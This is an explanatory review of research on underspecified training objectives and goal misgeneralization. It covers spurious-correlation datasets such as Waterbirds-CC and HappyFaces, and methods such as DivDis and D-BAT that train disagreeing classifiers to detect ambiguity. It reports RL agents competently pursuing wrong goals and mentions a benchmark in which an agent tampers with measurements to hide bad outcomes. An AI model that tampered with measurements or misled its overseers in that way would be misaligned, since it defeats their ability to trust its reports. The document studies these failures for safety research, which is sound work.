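# Testbeds with deliberately underspecified objectives: measuring whether an AI system notices that its goal is ambiguous

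## What an underspecified objective is, and what counts as noticing it

A training objective is underspecified when two or more goals fit everything the system met in training but call for different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety deliberately build this ambiguity into small test environments, or testbeds. They train a system on data that fit two goals equally well, then show it a case where the goals conflict and observe what it does. Often they record only which goal the system follows. It is harder to measure whether the system, or a monitor attached to it, gives any sign that training left its goal ambiguous.

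### Cows, camels and grass

The usual illustration is a program that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. A developer labels a collection of photographs and runs a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce the loss, which is the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a network can get every label right by responding either to the shape of the animal or only to the green of the grass. A network that relies on the green would probably mislabel a cow in the desert.

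The example has a basis in real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a recognition program tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with confidence 0.99, but tagged a photograph of a cow on a beach with words such as "water" and "seashore", and not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned cows and camels into a thought experiment in which most of the cows stand on green pasture. In the stricter version used in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), every cow does.

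If most but not all cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network that relies on grass gets the few cows on sand wrong, and training pushes against that reliance, even if only weakly. Arjovsky and colleagues could also use variation between sources. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable cue. If all the cows in both countries' photographs stand on grass, there are no such errors to correct and no difference to detect.

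The intended goal is what the designer wants the system to pursue, here sorting by animal. A proxy is another goal or feature that earns the same label or reward in training, here sorting by ground. A proxy can reflect a real pattern outside the data. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that cows and grass may well go together in the world too, but that isn't the correlation the developer wanted the model to learn. The correlation is complete when the intended goal and the proxy agree on every training example. A distinguishing input is one on which they require different answers, such as the cow in the desert.

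### The condition in symbols

The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a numerical reward and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, supply a convenient notation; the title refers to a platform game in which the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the training levels. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ the proxy. Let $E$ be the set of training environments and $E'$ a set of new ones. Write $\pi^R|_E$ for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much of $R$ as possible on $E$. Goal ambiguity is then the state in which

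$$\pi^{R}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \quad \text{but} \quad \pi^{R}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'}$$

The same behaviour is best under both rewards in training, but not outside it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a closely related condition goal-environment ambiguity.

Whether an input distinguishes two goals depends on behaviour, which can be hard to judge from how the input looks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which a mouse should find cheese that usually lies in one corner. It defines a maze as distinguishable if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, "go to the corner", falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than a set margin. Moving the cheese out of the corner isn't always enough to meet this definition.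 If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, every direct run to the corner collects it, so the maze doesn't distinguish the two goals.

They also proved that the problem can arise without complete correlation, because real training stops when performance is good enough. If the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in performance that training tolerates, some policy can pass training and still head for the corner in every new maze. If the correlation is complete, even perfect training would not help.

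For classifiers, Lee and colleagues describe the same predicament as a set of surviving hypotheses. Take $\mathcal{F}$, all the functions under consideration, and keep those whose expected loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ on the training source $p$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

The animal classifier and the grass classifier both belong to this near-optimal set. The standard safeguard in machine learning is to test on held-out data, but held-out pictures come from the same source, so the cows in them also stand on grass. If the loss is the error rate, two members of the set can disagree on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of pictures from the source, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, a thousand held-out pictures would contain at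 most two disagreements on average. If the correlation is complete, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect grass classifier never disagree on pictures from the source. More pictures of the same kind would not help to choose between them, but a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would settle the choice.

Training still returns one function, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that trivial choices can determine which one. They trained image, language and medical networks that differed only in choices such as the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. The networks scored about the same on held-out data but performed differently on tests built to probe specific behaviour.

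They separate this from a more familiar failure, in which the shortcut improves the training score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment that the image alone may lack, so ignoring it lowers accuracy. In the cow and camel case, the intended solution scores as well as the shortcut, so the training score doesn't favor either one.

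### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues the wrong goal on inputs unlike those in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations and distinguished it from capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent, whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent could succeed by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept receiving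 penalties. The agent's observations included these penalties, but its behaviour did not change.

The reward in that training was correct throughout, and the paper's main point is that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a correct specification. Shah and colleagues also attribute goals from behaviour alone. Their definition does not require an inner desire or an internal representation of a goal, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

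Ambiguity is a property of the training evidence and exists before anyone runs a test, whereas misgeneralization is something a particular trained system does. Training can be ambiguous even if the system learns the intended goal, whether by luck or because its architecture happens to favour that goal.

### What a testbed needs

A testbed of this kind has ambiguous training data, inputs that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and a channel through which the system can respond. The designer makes the data ambiguous mostly by removing examples where the goal and the proxy conflict. The designer has to know the proxy in advance to make the distinguishing inputs. The choice of channel determines what the experiment can measure.

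Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then placed it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs. That is misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines, but a success if the designer wanted yellow things. The agent could only move, so the test was a forced choice, which let it pick one goal or the other but gave it no way to indicate that it could not tell which was intended. The 89% measures a bias towards colour over shape, not whether the agent noticed the ambiguity.

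Other designs give the agent more ways to show that it has noticed the ambiguity. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a game-playing agent hand individual moves to an expert. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that shows a human two pictures, one for each reward it might be after, and lets the human choose. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to vague queries by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no recognition that anything was missing.

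A system that can flag ambiguity or ask for help can do so too often. A false alarm is a flag or a request for help when the goal was clear. A classifier that queries every picture will catch every ambiguous one, such as a cow in the desert, but it will also raise false alarms whenever the goal is clear.

### Four results that look alike

Experiments on these testbeds can produce four different findings that are easy to confuse. The system may follow the intended goal. It may flag an input as unfamiliar, which is novelty detection. It may represent both goals internally. Or the system or a monitor may signal that training does not determine the right answer for this input, and only this last finding is ambiguity detection. For example, four classifiers trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand could each produce a different one of these findings when shown the same black-and-white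 horned cow on a dune.

The outline classifier's architecture registers only silhouettes, so it has no information about the ground. It also has no check for unfamiliar pictures. It outputs "cow" with full confidence, which is what its developer intended. If the developer had wanted to sort terrain, the same output, with the same confidence, would have been an error.

Shown a cow on a dune, the filtered classifier goes by the ground and outputs "camel", but its developer has added a filter that compares the colours of each picture with those in the training set. Black and white patches on beige are new, so the filter fires. It would fire just as readily on a cow in a meadow under purple stage lights, where sorting by animal and sorting by ground give the same answer. The benchmark *Stranger Things* (2026) places cows alongside toilets, snowboards and microwaves. A cow beside a microwave in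 a pasture is about as odd as a cow on a dune, but the two ways of sorting still give the same answer.

Many novelty detectors do not even measure novelty well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a large family of them measures how unsure a classifier is about which of its known labels applies. A cat-and-dog classifier can confidently label an aeroplane as a dog, yet be unsure about an unclear picture of the kind it trained on.

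A third classifier represents both the animal's shape and the ground in its internal activations, but its last layer puts nearly all the weight on the ground. It confidently outputs "camel" and doesn't flag the ambiguity. Real networks come close to this. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on pictures in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. It got 38.4% right on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, so the network could already tell the birds apart. Some of that ability probably predates the ambiguous training, because the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection.

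*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a maze agent trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. Eleven channels inside the network track the cheese wherever it is, yet the agent sometimes ignores it and runs to the corner. Its choice is partly predictable from three distances in the maze, which gave predictions that were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This looks more like switching between goals than hesitation, so even a mixed record on inputs that distinguish the goals is poor evidence of doubt.

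The two-headed classifier has two outputs, which its developer trained to disagree wherever the data allow. One head relies on the ground and the other on horns. For the dune picture, the horn head outputs "cow" and the ground head outputs "camel", so a monitor correctly reports that training does not settle the label. The system does this even though neither head represents the intended goal (the horn head would misclassify a hornless cow) and nothing has checked whether the picture looks unusual. If forced to answer, the system defaults to the ground head and outputs "camel". An experiment that recorded only labels would score the outline classifier as correct and this one as wrong.

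### Training and requests

Goal ambiguity in this sense lies in a system's training. People also call a request ambiguous when a reader could take it in two ways, and there is now a large literature on whether language models cope with such requests. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes computing tasks with precise instructions and loosens them, for example by changing a request for an exact line count to a request for a suitable summary. It then records, among other things, whether the agent asks the user what was meant.

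In that setting, the gap is in text that the agent can read. The picture of the desert cow is clear, and the classifier has no instruction to reread. The gap is in its training data, which it can no longer access, so to signal the gap it would need some trace of what training did and did not determine. An agent that is good at asking about vague requests may or may not be good at noticing this kind of gap, so the two skills have to be tested separately.

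Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built an intermediate case in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. They put a few labelled sentences in a model's prompt, such as "The duck is in the canyon", where the label could depend on the animal or on the outdoor location. The ambiguity has the same structure as in the cows and camels example, except that the model can read the ambiguous examples while it answers.

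They also exclude a different problem, in which the task is clear but the input doesn't contain the answer. For example, the task might be to work out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", but the sentence leaves that unclear. A comparable photograph would show an animal on bare rock, too blurred for anyone to identify. Flagging that picture would be sensible, but if training had already made clear that the animal is what matters, the flag would be a false alarm about the goal.

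## Image and text datasets in which the label and a shortcut never come apart

Labels and shortcuts are rarely perfectly correlated in real photographs, as they would be if cows always appeared on grass and camels always on sand, so researchers create the correlation themselves. Some take a dataset in which a shortcut usually accompanies the label and delete every exception. Others compose each image from two parts that are perfectly correlated in the labelled data.

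### Deleting the exceptions

Waterbirds is a common starting point, in which the label is the type of bird and the proxy is the background. Sagawa and colleagues made it in 2019 by combining birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another, as *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes. The water backgrounds are lakes and oceans, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests, according to *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023).

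Most of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. Lee and colleagues deleted these 240 exceptions to make Waterbirds-CC (complete correlation). The deleted pictures made up only 5% of the training set, but they were the only labelled evidence that the task was to classify the bird rather than the background.

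Lee and colleagues did the same to CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs annotated with 40 attributes. In the usual version, the label is blond hair and the proxy is gender. They used four other pairs, including one where the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the proxy is lipstick. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses hair and gender, keeping only blond women and dark-haired men in the labelled data. Both papers call their version CelebA-CC, but their scores aren't comparable because the pairs differ.

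Each example in the text dataset MultiNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a network can do fairly well by looking for those words. Lee and colleagues kept all three labels in MultiNLI-CC. A network can't distinguish three labels by checking only whether a negation word is present, so it still has to compare the sentences to separate entailment from neutral. Daniels and colleagues merged entailment and neutral into one label, and in their version a network can label every training example correctly by looking for negation words.

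### Joining two parts

In MNIST-CIFAR, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a truck. The intended goal is to tell cars from trucks, and the digit is a much simpler proxy.

The construction can have more than two parts. Lee and colleagues also used collages of four blocks: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. All four predict the label perfectly in training, so at least four goals fit the data. But the blocks are only eight pixels wide. The best accuracy Lee and colleagues consider attainable is 99.7% for the digit but 68.7% for the photograph, so a system may miss the photograph goal because the photograph is hard to recognize.

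HappyFaces is a dataset of pictures of faces with a word written across them. The company Aligned AI released it in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word HAPPY on it and every unsmiling face has SAD, so a network could learn to classify the pictures by the word or by the expression.

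The official target in Waterbirds-CC is the bird, but HappyFaces has no official target, since a developer might want either an emotion classifier or a text reader. Aligned AI therefore requires two classifiers, one for each goal, and scores both. In principle, the system can then show a person a smiling face marked SAD and ask for the label. Aligned AI distinguishes this from asking about an unfamiliar picture, because the answer also shows which goal the developer had in mind.

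### What the learner receives

In all these datasets, the learner receives labelled examples in which the shortcut always matches the label, and unlabelled examples, some of which break that match. For Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues took the unlabelled pictures from the original validation set, in which half the birds of each type appear on the "wrong" background. The learner is not told which pictures those are, or that the background is the shortcut. The HappyFaces rules likewise forbid giving the learner any information, explicit or implicit, about which combination of word and expression an unlabelled picture contains.

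Some experiments allow the system a few queries, each of which reveals the label of one picture. Lee and colleagues allowed one query on MNIST-CIFAR and 16 on the CC datasets in their standard set-up. The queries are for choosing between classifiers that the system has already learned. Their method, DivDis, trains two that disagree. HappyFaces needs no queries for scoring because the system has to produce both classifiers.

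The unlabelled set helps the learner more than it may seem to, because the designer has chosen pictures in which two particular features no longer occur together. The learner only has to find that mismatch. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the unlabelled set specifies which differences between functions matter most. A network that had only the labelled pictures would not have this guidance.

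### The mix rate

The mix rate is the share of distinguishing inputs in a set of data. If $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ are the answers that two goals require for input $x$, and inputs come from a distribution $p_T$, then the mix rate is

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\left[\,C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\,\right]$$

A HappyFaces set of 1,000 unlabelled pictures with a mix rate of 10% contains 100 pictures in which word and expression conflict. Lee and colleagues use the similar term "mix ratio" to describe the labelled data instead. Their ratio is 0 when the label and the shortcut are completely correlated, and 1 when the labelled data have the same mixture as the target set.

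Low mix rates are harder partly because the learner gets fewer pictures on which the two goals conflict. Random queries also become less useful. At a mix rate of 10%, the two goals will agree on all of 16 randomly chosen pictures about 19% of the time ($0.9^{16}$), and the labels then can't show which goal is right. A system can avoid this by requesting labels for pictures on which its classifiers disagree, but only if it has already learned to tell the two goals apart.

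Training methods that push two classifiers to be statistically independent also have difficulty at low mix rates. If each goal assigns its two labels equally often, the correlation between the two goals' correct answers at mix rate $r$ is $1-2r$, which is zero at 50% but 0.8 at 10%. At 10%, such a method will therefore penalise the correct pair of classifiers. It can reduce the penalty by making them disagree about pictures in which word and expression match, where they should agree.

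Daniels and colleagues tested this on six fully correlated datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. DivDis, which encourages independence, did best at 50%, while D-BAT, which encourages disagreement on every unlabelled input, did best at 100%. Both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. The paper's own method, ACE, lets the user set a minimum mix rate, but it did poorly when that minimum was 50% and the true rate was lower. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) also found that methods in this family are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. A result at 50%, the rate in Waterbirds-CC, is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would perform when conflicts are rare.

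HappyFaces has two scores, both of which favor methods that work at low mix rates. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of test pictures right, and the second is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. Aligned AI reported 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903.

### Why 0.75 is the floor on HappyFaces

Those scores look less impressive once the baseline is clear. The HappyFaces validation set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression, so half of its pictures are in conflict. Suppose a system learns only to read the word and submits two copies of the same text classifier. The copy entered as the text classifier scores 100%. The copy entered as the expression classifier is right on the half where word and expression match and wrong on the other half, so it scores 50%. The average is

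$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.00 + 0.50) = 0.75$$

This system has found one goal without detecting that there is another. Aligned AI gives the same figure but attributes it to "mostly random behaviour", which suggests that the score arises in a slightly different way. If both classifiers are right whenever word and expression match and guess at random whenever they conflict, each scores 0.75. Either way, only performance above 0.75 is evidence that the system has separated the goals. On a scale where 0.75 counts as zero and a perfect score as one, 0.925 becomes 0.70 and 0.903 becomes 0.61.

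The floor depends on the mix rate of the test set, which can differ from that of the unlabelled training pictures. If a share $m$ of test pictures are in conflict, two copies of a perfect text classifier average $1 - m/2$, which is 95% when 10% of the pictures are in conflict. Such a high floor is a good reason to test on an even mixture, however few conflicts the unlabelled training pictures contain.

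### Older methods on the harder datasets

Waterbirds-CC and similar datasets use a different score, worst-group accuracy. Researchers group the test examples by label and proxy, such as waterbirds on land, compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest. Average accuracy can hide complete failure in some groups. For example, a network that classified birds only by background would get 50% of an evenly mixed test set right, but 0% of the waterbirds on land.

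Researchers had already developed methods to raise worst-group accuracy on the original datasets. Group DRO gives extra weight in training to whichever group the network handles worst. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Both rely on exceptions in the labelled data, and the CC versions have none. Lee and colleagues expected them to fail, and reported these worst-group accuracies in per cent:

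| Method | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC (open mouth, lipstick) | CelebA-CC (attractive, smiling) | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |

All three methods scored below random guessing on Waterbirds-CC, though Group DRO's shortfall is well within the variation between runs. A score far below chance, like the 7.0% for ordinary training, is what one would expect from a network that has learned the proxy well and applies it consistently. On MNIST-CIFAR, the older methods did no better than 50%. A network that classified every digit correctly and ignored the vehicle would also score 50%, because digits and vehicles are unrelated in the test images.

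The comparison is also uneven, because the older methods didn't use the unlabelled pictures. The exact scores can vary widely between similarly trained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues' network scored 38.4% on its worst group, compared with 7.0% here. The failure shows that reweighting can't recover a distinction missing from the labelled data, but it is much weaker evidence of how badly any given network will do.

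### The clustering objection

A commenter under the HappyFaces post argued that the task was really clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups of similar items. An algorithm could sort the pictures into four clusters and use the labelled set to identify the two in which word and expression match. Assigning the other two clusters to HAPPY and SAD in each of the two possible ways then gives the two classifiers. The commenter didn't expect this simple version to win, because its first step ignores the labels, but thought a more specialised clustering algorithm might.

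This is a fair description of the task, and it helps explain why low mix rates are hard, because two of the four clusters shrink. It also shows how much the benchmark simplifies the problem. The collages have four two-valued features, which already give sixteen combinations to sort. Real pictures of faces also vary in age, lighting and hair, so the clusters may not match word and expression. Daniels and colleagues concede a version of this problem for their own method, whose classifiers may disagree over unrelated features.

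Another commenter, who wanted to turn the benchmark into a hackathon, asked how to stop entrants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the word and the other only the face. The critic agreed this would be cheating on a benchmark, but said a customer buying a safety product would want its engineers to use everything they knew about the problem. Aligned AI replied that HappyFaces was a toy model of monitoring in deployment. It said engineers with domain knowledge would train and monitor the main model, and an automated tool would help them notice when features that used to appear together no longer did. The critic accepted this framing.

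The reply answers the point about domain knowledge, but it makes the low mix rates more important, because a monitor that needs half of all incoming pictures to be in conflict would notice the problem very late. Aligned AI says the ultimate aim is to detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or even from a hypothetical one the system predicts it might encounter.

The hackathon took place in early 2023, when EffiSciences announced it with Challenge Data, a French competition site. The site describes a dataset called human_age, which contains photographs of faces with the word "old" or "young" written across them. The word matches the face in all of the labelled photographs and half of the unlabelled ones, so the mix rate is 50%.

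### Datasets in use in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 suite from Daniels and colleagues contains Waterbirds-CC, their versions of CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, MNIST-CIFAR, a similar dataset that joins digits to clothing, and a simple set of 2D points. They also used a text benchmark on measurement tampering, which is closer to a safety problem. A model learns to predict whether an outcome is actually good from cases in which the measurements are always accurate, so the outcome is good exactly when the measurements look good. In the untrusted cases, an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. About 10% of those cases are fake positives, so the method has to work with few examples in which the measurements and the outcome disagree.

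Much of the work from 2026 uses the original datasets, in which the shortcut sometimes gives the wrong label. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI with these exceptions still in the labelled data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) strengthens the correlation by leaving blond men out of the labelled CelebA pictures. Dark-haired women remain, so a network that sorts by gender still makes errors in training.

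Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, raised worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without being told which pictures were exceptions. The method applies a fixed disturbance to every training picture, picks out those whose predicted label flips, and gives them more weight in a new round of training. Flips are far more common among the exceptions because the network has fitted those individually instead of through the shared rule. Waterbirds-CC is fully correlated and has no exceptions to find, so this kind of progress on ordinary Waterbirds doesn't carry over to it.

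## Training several hypotheses and reading their disagreement

If the labelled pictures contain no exceptions, a system needs another way to find the second goal. One method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), trains several classifiers, or hypotheses, that all fit the labelled pictures, while encouraging different answers on unlabelled ones. If the classifiers disagree on a picture, training may not have settled its label. Lee and colleagues built DivDis to produce accurate classifiers, so most of the evidence about it concerns accuracy, and its value as an ambiguity detector is partly inferred.

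### How DivDis works

DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs. The shared part, called the backbone, turns a picture into a list of features. Each output, called a head, is a small final layer that turns those features into a label. Two heads are the default. Training minimises a sum of three terms over the heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

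The first term, $C_i$, is the cross-entropy of head $i$ on the labelled pictures. This is the usual loss for classifiers, and it is low when the head gives the correct labels high probability.

The second term covers the unlabelled pictures. It penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

$$I_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

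Here $\hat{y}_i$ is head $i$'s answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were statistically independent. If they are independent, the penalty is zero.

A head could also bring that penalty to zero by answering "cow" for every unlabelled picture, because a constant answer carries no information about the other head's answers. The third term, $R_i = D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y))$, discourages this by penalizing differences between the head's mix of answers and the mix $p(y)$ that the designer expects. Removing this term lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 82.4% to 77.5%. The designer also chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and Lee and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 10 for Waterbirds-CC and 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC.

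Two heads can give exactly opposite answers and still rely on the same feature, so the simpler method of rewarding them for giving different answers doesn't ensure that they learn different features. For example, a head that answers "camel" whenever it detects grass uses the same information as the ordinary ground classifier.

Suppose the unlabelled set has four pictures, one for each combination of animal and ground, and the first head sorts by ground. The labelled pictures require the second head to answer "cow" for a cow on grass and "camel" for a camel on sand. Its answers to the other two are open, which leaves four possible heads:

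| Unlabelled picture | First head (ground) | Copy of first head | Animal | "Cow" if either cue fits | "Cow" only if both fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | camel | camel | cow | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | cow | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Mutual information with first head, in bits | | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

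Only the animal head scores zero. It and the ground head together produce each of the four possible pairs of answers exactly once, as expected if their answers are independent. The copy scores a full bit because the ground head's answer determines its own. An exact opposite of the ground head would also score one bit, but it would get the labelled pictures wrong.

The ground and animal heads disagree about the cow on sand and the camel on grass. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how far apart the heads' predictions are, requests labels for the top few and keeps the head that gets the most right. One label is enough in this example, and one was also enough on MNIST-CIFAR, where random queries worked with a budget of 32.

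Sometimes a person can choose between the heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a classifier's answer, to a training image that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one and the vehicle for the other.

### Results from 2022

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks. Using queries to choose the better of those two networks raised the figure only to 36.0%, so neither was a good bird classifier. DivDis also reached 71.5% on MultiNLI-CC, well ahead of the older methods.

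DivDis used four labels from the target set and beat two methods that used 128. One added the 128 labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done. Unlike DivDis, neither method used the unlabelled pictures.

The gain was much smaller on a set of chest X-rays in which the shortcut arose naturally. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a thin tube used to treat it, so a network could partly rely on the tube. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC (a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.717 to 0.737.

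### Why ordinary ensembles agree

Engineers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of doubt. But the members usually differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and they share a bias towards whatever is easiest to learn. If water and forest are easier to recognise than the shape of a bird, every member may learn to classify birds by their background. They will then all classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and a monitor that checks for disagreement will not flag the image.

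The members of an ensemble can agree even when no feature is easier than the others. Lee and colleagues trained networks on points with three coordinates, each of which predicted the label. The separately trained networks all relied on the three about equally, while the DivDis heads diverged towards relying on single coordinates.

This is compatible with the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that networks trained from different random seeds behaved differently on specially built tests. Changing the seed produces some variation, but it can be too small, or of the wrong kind, to give one network that sorts by bird and another that sorts by background.

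In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then measured their uncertainty on artificial blends of the two digits, including some that extrapolated beyond either digit. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the point where the answer switched from 0 to 1, while pairs trained with the paper's method, D-BAT, were also uncertain far from that point.

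### Opposition and gradients

D-BAT trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while opposing the first on unlabelled data. For two labels, the penalty on an unlabelled example is

$$-\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right)$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks' answers differ, if each draws its answer independently. On coloured digits, where colour predicted the digit perfectly in training, the better D-BAT network got 90.2% right when colours were random. Ordinary training got 12.3%.

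Simply penalising agreement causes trouble if the unlabelled set also contains cows on grass, because the penalty then pushes the second network to contradict its training labels. The network might avoid the conflict by learning to tell the labelled pictures from the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to find diverse features when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a second feature.

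They also trained ensembles on five of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures from another dataset, CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave one label a probability above 0.9, whereas the highest probability from D-BAT ensembles was mostly below 0.7. This is useful for detecting novel inputs, but the intended goal may be perfectly clear even if none of the five labels fits the new picture.

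An earlier method, published by Teney and colleagues in 2021, penalises pairs of models whose outputs respond alike to small changes in the training inputs. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, it reached only 33.4% on Waterbirds-CC. On the four-block collages, it outperformed DivDis with up to 96 models.

### Dependence on the unlabelled data

DivDis can find an ambiguity only if its unlabelled data contain it. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, varied the unlabelled MNIST-CIFAR images and found that the accuracy of both DivDis and D-BAT approached chance as the correlation between digit and vehicle became complete. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best rate. Changing the weight on disagreement or training more classifiers did not recover the lost accuracy.

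The effect was milder on CelebA-CC. A version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another had an average accuracy of 73.2% at a mix rate of 0%, 86.1% at 50% and 84.8% at 100%.

Unlabelled pictures also help less when they show the wrong objects. D-BAT reached 73.3% when its unlabelled images joined digits to cars and trucks, but 58.0% when they joined digits to other things, such as frogs and cats.

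For a detector, the larger problem is that independence fixes the amount of disagreement in advance. Two independent heads that each use both labels half the time will disagree on half the unlabelled pictures, however many are in conflict. Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of heads minimises the penalty at only one mix rate. The method therefore partly sets the amount of disagreement, which makes that amount a poor estimate of how much ambiguity there is.

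If 10 of 100 unlabelled pictures were in conflict, fully independent heads would disagree on 50, so at least 40 of those disagreements would be false alarms. If all 100 were in conflict, they would miss half. Benoit and colleagues showed the second case with points on a plane, where one goal separated the labels with a horizontal line and the other with a vertical line. With the first classifier fixed on the horizontal line, the sequential version of DivDis found the vertical line at a mix rate of 50%. At 100%, it found a diagonal halfway between the two, which matched neither goal.

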